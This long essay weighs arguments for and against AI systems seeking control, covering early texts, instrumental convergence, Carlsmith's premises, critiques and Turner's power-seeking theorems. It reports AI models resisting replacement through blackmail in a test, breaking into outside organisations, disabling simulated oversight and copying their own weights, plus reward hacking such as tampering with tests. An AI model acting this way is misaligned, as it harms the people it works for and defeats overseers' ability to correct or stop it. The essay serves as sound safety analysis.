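# Could a general-purpose AI system seek control of other computers and machines? The expert case for and against

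## What the concern is and where it came from

Some computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies think that AI systems could one day take control of other people's computers and machines, help to build systems stronger than themselves, and eventually replace humans as the ones who decide what happens. Other experts find this implausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes some researchers who consider human extinction plausible and others who argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. The debate is hard to follow partly because "control" can mean at least six things, and because the concern combines separate claims, some of which a person can accept while rejecting the rest.

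### General-purpose AI systems and agents

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which can do only one. Its central part is a model, which consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. These determine how strongly the units of a network act on one another. Software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by running the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of output that developers want. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers cannot fully predict the behaviour that this process produces. Much of the concern starts with this unpredictability.

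A trained model is stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy of its weights and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers turn a model into a usable system by adding software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human input. For example, if a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow, the model might produce a line of text requesting the server's log. The surrounding software treats that line as an instruction, fetches the log and feeds it back to the model, which produces the next instruction, perhaps to test the database. This repeats until the task ends or somebody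 stops it.

How far the loop reaches depends on what people connect it to. Most computers check a credential, such as a password or a digital key, before accepting an instruction, and a valid credential works the same whether a person or a program presents it. Networks carry the instruction to machines in other buildings and countries. Cloud companies rent out servers through a web page or an automated request, so an agent with an account and a way to pay can obtain another computer without anyone touching hardware. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an agent's access (the channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (the actions its operators have authorised). A customer-service chatbot has little access and few permissions. For tests, developers usually place an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems.

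### Six meanings of control

When someone claims that an AI system could "take control of other computers", the claim may be any of these:

1. Permitted use. A hotel gives an agent a login to its booking system, and the agent changes reservations.
2. Unauthorised access, meaning use of a computer that its owner has not permitted. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, as The Korea Times reported in *AI industry debate*.
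3. Lasting presence on a machine. An agent leaves behind a program that keeps running on an office server after the staff believe the job is over.
4. Self-replication, in which an AI system puts a working copy of itself on another machine. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers the code and weights that the researchers had presented as its own. Copying the files is only part of it, since the copy also has to run.
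5. Command of infrastructure or physical machines. An agent at a power company switches sections of the grid on and off.
6. Power over people. A firm's directors approve whatever an agent recommends, because nobody left on the staff can check its work.

An agent can gain one kind of control on this list without first gaining the others. If a grid operator gives an agent full permission to run the switches, the agent has the fifth kind of control without the second, third or fourth. A break-in also does not automatically lead to anything further. An intruder that loses its access an hour later has achieved only unauthorised access. The July break-ins are evidence for the second item on the list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was describing something much larger when he warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to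 a year unless companies put more time into safeguards.

The feared outcome is usually called loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Experts disagree on where it begins. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agent that could not be shut down for one afternoon might meet the European definition but fall far short of the one Bengio and colleagues use.

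*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three grades. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, which includes human extinction. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened may have different grades in mind.

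### Five claims that can fail separately

The full concern, which runs from an AI breaking into other computers to the displacement of humanity, depends on more than one claim being true. Displacement here means that people no longer decide what happens, whether they lose that role by force or hand it over gradually, and not merely that they lose their jobs.

| Claim | How it could fail on its own | Evidence that bears on it |
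|---|---|---|
| Systems will be able to take control | Defences improve as fast as the agents do, or agents keep breaking down on long tasks | Tests that tell an agent to try; real break-ins |
| Some systems will be inclined to | Very capable systems stay within what people ask of them | Philosophical argument; mathematics; tests in which nobody tells the agent to break the rules; real incidents |
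| They will help design stronger successors | Research stalls for want of chips, data or time for experiments | Company measurements of how much research AI does; economic models |
| People will not stop them in time | Operators notice and switch the system off | The course of real incidents; tests of monitoring; historical comparison |
| People will be displaced | Machines run a great many computers while people keep hold of law, money and armed force | Economic models; historical comparison |

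Surveys of experts touch every row, though what they measure is opinion.

The difference between the first two rows causes the most confusion. Ability is whether a system can do something if it tries; inclination is whether it tries without being told to. Tests often blur the two. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. This is decent evidence of ability but weak evidence of inclination, because the instruction did much to prompt the behavior. To learn about inclination, researchers have to ask "how often and why" systems use such abilities, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it.

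Most of the worry about inclination concerns misaligned systems, which have goals or show behaviour that their developers did not intend and would not want. But even a perfectly obedient system could try to escape oversight if someone ordered it to, whether out of malice or from a belief that AI systems deserve freedom. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that people might deliberately release a highly independent agent.

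Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the test evidence on the first two claims in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, grading 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the state of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study earned a high mark for whether its findings would carry over to real use, and they suspect that responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours at all. Their evidence also stops at systems from mid-2025. The verdict of Bengio and colleagues is dated too. In February 2026, five months before the break-ins at outside organisations, they found early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".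 Real incidents are more lifelike than tests, but there are few of them and they were not designed to settle a question.

Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, ends up with about a 33 per cent chance for all five together, so finding every step likely is not a reason to feel certain of the conclusion. That figure is not the chance of displacement, though, because displacement could happen in other ways. If the third claim failed, systems that people designed could still be strong enough to cause it. It could also happen if the first two claims both failed. Bengio and colleagues separate "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight, from a "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer direct the result. *Signals in the Noise* reports a similar argument,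 that small improvements in AI could gradually reduce human influence without any system seeking power. The loss-of-control chapter of *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the review by Uuk and colleagues both concentrate on the active kind, so a reassuring result from either would not rule out the passive kind.

### The early texts, 1863 to 1965

The passive route is also the oldest. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". It applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler expected the change to take ages. People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better for it, since the machines would need them for food, repairs and building new ones. The machines,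 which have no ambition or evil passions, become dominant because people devote more and more of their lives to tending them.

Butler claimed that machines would displace humans, but his claim did not depend on the machines being hostile, and he did not predict human extinction. He thought machines that reproduce without human help were a very remote prospect. The letter ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine and then offering the subject to the local Philosophical Society, which suggests that he was not entirely serious. Butler later used the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

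In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) considered what would happen if people built thinking machines. Alan Turing was a British mathematician who helped to found computer science. He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. With *Erewhon* in mind, he concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His claim was conditional and concerned what the machines would be able to do. He did not say when the first thinking machine would be built, why machines would want control, or what they would do with it.

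Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described existing draughts programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The programs learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. His main worry was speed. A machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than its owner, because it may finish acting before the owner understands what it is doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot step in, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

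The machine in Wiener's bottle factory pursues its owner's objective, but far too literally. Newspapers still get this slightly wrong. The Korea Times, for example, reported that Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives. One passage gives that reading some support. In it, Wiener compared the machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating a duller Roman master, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together". But this was only an analogy, and he didn't explain how a machine would come to have its own aims. He did argue in detail for the fourth claim, that people may not stop a machine in time.

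The third claim comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The general process of AI systems designing better AI systems, which then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. Whether it would speed up as Good supposed is a question for economic models and measurement.

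Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote this conclusion, though Gizmodo, for one, left out the condition. Good did not predict that the machine would fail to meet this condition, and he supported building it. He opened his paper by asserting that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had written that a "selfish" machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself, which could slow the explosion, though he thought that letting the machine improve itself would get round the difficulty. In the same piece, he wrote that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come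 into conflict.

Together the four men stated most of the modern concern, but on the second claim, none of them gave a general reason why a machine without malice would try to gain control. Butler's machines have no ambitions, Turing gave no motive, Wiener's machines carry out orders too well, and Good supposed only in passing that a machine might be selfish. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed a general reason, called instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as survival and gaining resources.

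## Philosophical arguments about why a system would want control

### The chess robot

The argument for instrumental convergence usually starts with a harmless goal, such as playing chess. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper that later writers built on, by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He thought it could. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless the robot was designed very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

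A chess-playing robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to win as many games as possible against good players. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else, as a commuter wants a train ticket. Omohundro pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot needs computing power to work out its moves, could spend money on chess books and tutors, and cannot win games while unplugged. Computers, money and continued operation therefore become instrumental goals.

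Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot plays ten games a day and wins six. Its owner plans to unplug it after 100 days, when it will have won 600 games. If it could keep running for 1,000 days, it would win 6,000. If it tries to stop the owner and fails, the owner unplugs it at once, before it has won anything. A robot that considers only expected wins, and gives no weight to the owner's safety or property, will resist if it puts its chance of success above 10 per cent, since a tenth of 6,000 is 600. Extra computers that raised its score from six wins a day to eight would add 2,000 wins over the 1,000 days, and a second copy on another machine could play another ten games a day.

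The same numbers show what might hold the robot back. Below 10 per cent it does as the owner wishes, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger system with the same goal would behave. The designers could also make the robot count a break-in as a loss, which is roughly what Omohundro meant when he called for "prosocial terms" in the goals of such systems. With a penalty of 1,000 wins, breaking into other computers would not be worthwhile over 100 days, when it would bring only 200 extra wins, but it would be over 1,000 days. A ban that no number of wins could outweigh would solve this, provided the designers could describe everything it should cover.

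The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the argument a general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He named five things that would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Keeping the same goals is the least obvious of these. If somebody reprograms the chess robot to play draughts as well, it will win fewer games of chess, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thought that keeping the same goals was more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another continues with the same goal. Such resistance to change could also make it harder for people to correct a goal they got wrong.

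Bostrom added qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to win a partner's trust, or choose not to improve its reasoning because it can get reliable expert advice. Acquiring resources may not benefit an agent that cannot easily use them or that faces rivals of similar strength. His conclusion that an agent would acquire resources without limit applies mainly to a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

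A modest goal does not necessarily prevent an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. This argument holds only if checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. If the agent also cared slightly about saving electricity, it would soon stop.

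Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposed instead building machines that try to satisfy people's objectives while remaining unsure what those objectives are, and that treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt suggests that it was doing something wrong. A system's incentive to survive therefore depends on the form of its goal as well as on its intelligence.

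The argument also depends on how consistently the agent pursues its goals, and Omohundro and Bostrom disagreed about whether an agent would make itself consistent. Omohundro described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, spending money without becoming better off, and others could exploit it. He expected self-improving systems to remove all such inconsistencies until they behaved as if they were maximising a single score. Bostrom replied, in effect, that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. The disagreement matters more now because any goals a language model has come from training rather than from code its developers write, and the model may have several goals or inconsistent ones.

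Real chess programs do none of the things that Omohundro described. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. The objection is correct, because a chess engine represents pieces and legal moves but not a plug, so it cannot count being unplugged as a loss. Omohundro's argument can only apply to systems whose model of the world includes the machines they run on and the people who control them.

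### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith included that restriction in a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He tried to avoid relying on the idea that an AI system maximises a single score. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

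1. It will become possible and affordable to build a certain kind of system. This needs three properties to come together. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems. This needs planning agents to be worth more to their buyers than safer tools that only answer questions or do narrow jobs.
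3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use. This needs a real difference in difficulty, and it needs the faults to stay hidden or to seem tolerable at the time of sale.
4. Some of the systems in use will meet situations in which they do seek power, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them. This needs only some systems to fail, but they have to fail because of their objectives rather than through ordinary incompetence.
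5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. This needs people, and any AI systems on their side, to fail at containing it.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This needs a judgement about what makes a future good, since no measurement could establish it.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. None of the premises requires AI systems to design their own successors.

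Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith needs it because a system can be misaligned without seeking power. He describes a system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one of them during certain storms. The result may be very harmful, but the system isn't trying to get more computers or stop engineers from replacing it. Carlsmith claims that if a system plans ahead in pursuit of a bad objective and understands what power can do, we should by default expect some bad power-seeking as well. He adds that a system with good objectives also has uses for power, but its objectives can rule out unacceptable ways of getting it. For example, an agent can seek resources acceptably by asking its employer for a bigger computing budget.

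Carlsmith cites an early, small-scale example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The researchers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching objects. Both teams still learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away so the seekers couldn't use it. Training can evidently teach a system to acquire resources without directly rewarding it for doing so. But the simulation was simple, taking the objects broke no rule, and it is unclear how much the players were planning, if at all.

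### How training could produce an unwanted goal

This matters only if a system ends up with an objective its developers did not intend. Training could produce such an objective in two ways, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples of both. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes the argument but accepts that both ways are real.

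Developers can reward a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Researchers in 2017 described a simulated gardener that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none, and it stopped watering the plants. Earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

The other way can happen even if the developers reward exactly the right thing. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was useful in training, and the agent came to treat it as worthwhile in itself. When the researchers put it in a new environment with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It is harder to catch than a bad reward because the agent would have scored well in training with either goal.

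Both cases come from simple systems in small artificial worlds, and neither agent tried to gain power over anybody. They show that training can go wrong in these ways, but Thorstad disputes whether it would go wrong badly enough in a very capable system.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophically pursued

Thorstad begins with Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, which states that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks the first claim does not imply the second, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third, stronger claim anyway.

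The weakest claim is that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would actually pursue power. The strongest is that many agents would probably pursue it so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer pays him every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend those values occasionally, but he would not abandon them for a large gain. Very few people seek power at such cost to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity. An agent with several goals does not automatically sacrifice all the others for the one that power would serve best.

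Showing that AI systems will be misaligned does not fill the gap, because misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument requires systems that give little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or systems that do give it weight but value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the harm. The chess robot with a penalty of 1,000 wins for each break-in is a small example of the second kind. Thorstad sees no evidence that training produces faults on that scale. He says that no known example of a goal that generalised wrongly comes close, and that many of the examples depend on the systems being very simple.

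I think this is too quick only in one respect.

Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power harmfully, and his fifth concerns their combined effects. If companies run millions of agents, a rare fault could be enough to start harmful power-seeking. A rare fault would also leave the great majority of agents available to help people contain it, so this reply defends the fourth premise but weakens the fifth.

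Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's inference succeeds. Bostrom was mostly describing agents that could exist, whereas Thorstad is asking what agents will probably be like. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, stresses the words "could be" in his supposition that programmers could give an AI stable final goals strong enough to override everything else. Thorstad has not shown that agents will share his scruples about banks, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the risk is small. He concludes that the leading arguments, including the mathematical ones, fail to establish the strongest claim.

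### Does understanding a norm make a system follow it?

Thorstad argues that language models give some reason for optimism because they understand instructions and morals well. He challenges a story of Russell's in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad put the request to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He also cites earlier work that found language models show a high degree of moral understanding.

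This is a good answer to Russell's story, in which the system fails because it takes a sentence too literally. Language models are good at working out what people mean. But training does not give a model its goals by stating them in a sentence. Suppose developers reward a model whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests. If it passes by tampering with the tests and nobody notices, it gets the same reward as for honest work, and that reward strengthens the tendency to tamper. The model may understand that this is cheating, and a better understanding of the tests might even help it find the loophole.

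Bostrom refers to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A shoplifter, for example, usually knows that stealing is wrong but steals anyway. If Hume was right, a system could have flawless beliefs about morality and no motive to act on them. Philosophers still argue about this, but even those who reject Hume's view would have to show that a language model has the kind of understanding that motivates action.

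GPT-4o's reply is weak evidence in any case, because the model gave up nothing by saying the right thing. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help its cause by announcing the plan. A trustworthy system and a deceptive one would therefore answer his question the same way.

Behaviour is better evidence. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) discusses two cases. In a test, an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. In the other case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such models can presumably explain what is wrong with blackmail and hacking. If so, understanding a norm does not guarantee that a system will follow it.

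Thorstad could accept this and still keep most of his argument. He says that a system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, much as a person who cheats on expenses may be incapable of murder. Developers also train models to behave well, not just to describe good behaviour. Moral understanding may make the worst outcomes less likely because that training can build on it. How much less likely depends on how systems behave under pressure, which researchers cannot establish by asking them about ethics.

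### No drive to dominate

Another objection is that the worry projects human ambition onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in 2018, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, writing together in 2019, argue that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. Humans have both because we evolved as social animals, and status and power helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In their view, nobody has to build that urge into a machine, and making the machine more intelligent will not create it. Carlsmith lists all three among the critics whose objections he tried to take into account.

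The argument from instrumental goals is that a system would seek control because control helps it achieve its other goals, not because it has an urge to dominate. Omohundro's word "drive" can suggest such an urge, but he meant a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-preservation to the observation that a chess player that is turned off can't play chess. Bostrom compared instrumental goals to filling in a tax return. Nobody would say that people have a drive to do it, but most do because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

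The tax comparison also supports part of the objection. People file tax returns to avoid penalties, and they would stop if the penalties and the tax office disappeared. Likewise, an agent that seeks power only as a means should stop when the drawbacks become too great or success too unlikely, whereas one that wants power for its own sake might continue. Monitoring and secure computers could therefore change the first kind of agent's behaviour without changing its goals. However, Bostrom warned that an agent that behaves well because this serves its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

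Training, like evolution, might create an urge for power. Carlsmith mentions that a system might come to value power for its own sake because having it went along with good performance during training. That would resemble what happened with the keys and chests. It would also let critics of LeCun and Pinker point to a drive for power, although the main argument doesn't need one.

A related dispute is whether an AI system has to want anything in the full sense of the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, ask in a 2025 book whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and leave the answer to the reader's definition of the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that whether an AI becomes conscious and has real wants matters for predicting what it will do. It is hard to see how this applies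 to Stockfish, since anyone who assumes that the program will choose strong moves will predict its play fairly well, whether or not it experiences anything. Consciousness might make a difference in a system with richer motives, such as fear or resentment, but the argument from instrumental goals doesn't rely on those.

### Would a general intelligence question an absurd goal?

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, make a more radical objection in an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it assumes a system whose intelligence is general enough to overpower humanity but that can't notice it is carrying out a command absurdly.

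Archer and Suhendra accept that a chess engine does not evaluate whether a game is worth winning. It doesn't need to, because every situation it will meet is a legal chess position. The real world keeps producing situations that nobody planned for, so an agent there has to be able to reconsider whether a failing plan made sense in the first place. They see this ability as part of pursuing a goal in the real world. They argue that a system that turned the planet into paperclips would lack it, and so would not be generally intelligent.

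The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent with that skill whose goal is to make paperclips will constantly question its plans and switch when it finds a better one, but it can do this without questioning whether paperclips are worth having. It may even understand that the people who built it never wanted this many paperclips, but that gives it no reason to stop unless it cares what they wanted.

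Archer and Suhendra could answer that Bostrom has defined intelligence too narrowly. Some philosophers would go further and say that there are objective moral truths which a sufficiently intelligent being would discover and feel bound by. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) treats this view, moral realism, as one of four possible weak points in the theory. Bostrom anticipated this objection, arguing that even if full rationality includes moral insight, a system could lack that insight and still be extremely good at planning, and therefore dangerous. Reserving the word "intelligence" for beings that also judge their goals wisely would not make such a system any less capable.

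The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. Perhaps learning to work with people on open-ended tasks also tends to teach a system to check what they meant. Showing this would require evidence about particular training methods, which Archer and Suhendra's argument about the meaning of general intelligence cannot provide. Their objection is also in some tension with the one from LeCun and Pinker. If intelligence brings no particular motives with it, it gives a system no tendency to reject bad goals, just as it gives it no desire to dominate.

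Archer and Suhendra are less reassuring about existing systems than their title suggests. They call language models "plot extenders" that continue a story begun by earlier text and cannot recognize that it has become absurd. They read the blackmail and the Hugging Face break-in as signs of this limit rather than of rebellion. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, which Shalizi wrote with a co-author and first published in *The Economist*, similarly describes agents as accumulated human culture that can narrate itself and act out the narrative in the world. On either account, an agent could break into a computer without any lasting goal of its own, because that is how the story it is continuing would go. Instrumental convergence would then be the wrong explanation for the break-in, but the computer's owner would still need protection from it. If language models cannot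 step back from a bad plan, more tools and longer tasks will give them more opportunities to carry one out.

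## What the mathematics of power-seeking proves

Bostrom argues that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Stating this mathematically requires a definition of a goal, a definition of power, and a way of counting goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplies all three and proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with most goals does best by keeping its options open, and in particular by avoiding being shut down. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on what "most" means.

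### States, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is one complete arrangement of the maze, the ghosts and the player, and an action is a move in some direction. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a rate near 1.

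The reward function represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the most discounted reward possible.

The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E means the average over reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent has no influence over the state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can instead choose between two other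 states and stay in the one with the higher reward, its starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the places where they can eventually settle matter. Suppose one set of these places contains a copy of another, so that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Then, for most reward functions, it is optimal to settle somewhere in the larger set. Shutdown gives the agent only one place to settle, so if staying on gives it at least two others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while avoiding it keeps thousands of possibilities open.

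"Most" has a technical meaning here. The theorem guarantees that if you shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Each version counts once, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

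### Three chances in four

Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can move to any of three end states and stay there. The four end states, counting shutdown, have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order.

The four rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them, shutdown has the reward of 10, so a patient optimal agent shuts itself down. In the other 18, or 75 per cent, another end state has the 10 and the agent stays on. The percentage is the same if the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, because each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

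Small changes to the example move that number a long way:

| Change | Agent avoids shutdown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | The best of four equal candidates is one of the other three |
| Designers fix the shutdown reward at 0.9; the others are random between 0 and 1 | 27% | All three others fall below 0.9 about 73% of the time |
| The modeller treats the three end states as one, "still running" | 50% | One candidate against one |
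| The modeller divides "still running" into 99 end states | 99% | Ninety-nine candidates against one |
| The agent cares only about the next step | 50% | It compares shutdown with the junction and ignores what lies beyond |

The third and fourth rows are the most troubling because only the description has changed, not the machine or its off switch. A real office has no official list of end states, so 75 per cent cannot be an estimate of how often a real system would resist its operators. The example also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action does, that staying on carries no penalty, and that nobody can stop it from staying on. Unlike the chess robot, this agent does not have to weigh its chance of success before resisting.

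An action that leads to greater power isn't always the better choice, either. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. The example at least shows that their result isn't true just by definition.

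### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, would switch it from one kind of outcome to another.

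They illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six orders make death the best outcome and four make a fruit best. Their theorem generalises this count. If every setting that leads to death can be changed in *n* distinct ways into one that leads to survival, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. With three outcomes against one, the ratio is three to one, as in the earlier example. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour the larger set of outcomes as the smaller one.

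Even a simple procedure can be retargetable. One example reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1, so changing the 1 to any other number makes it choose survival. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable.

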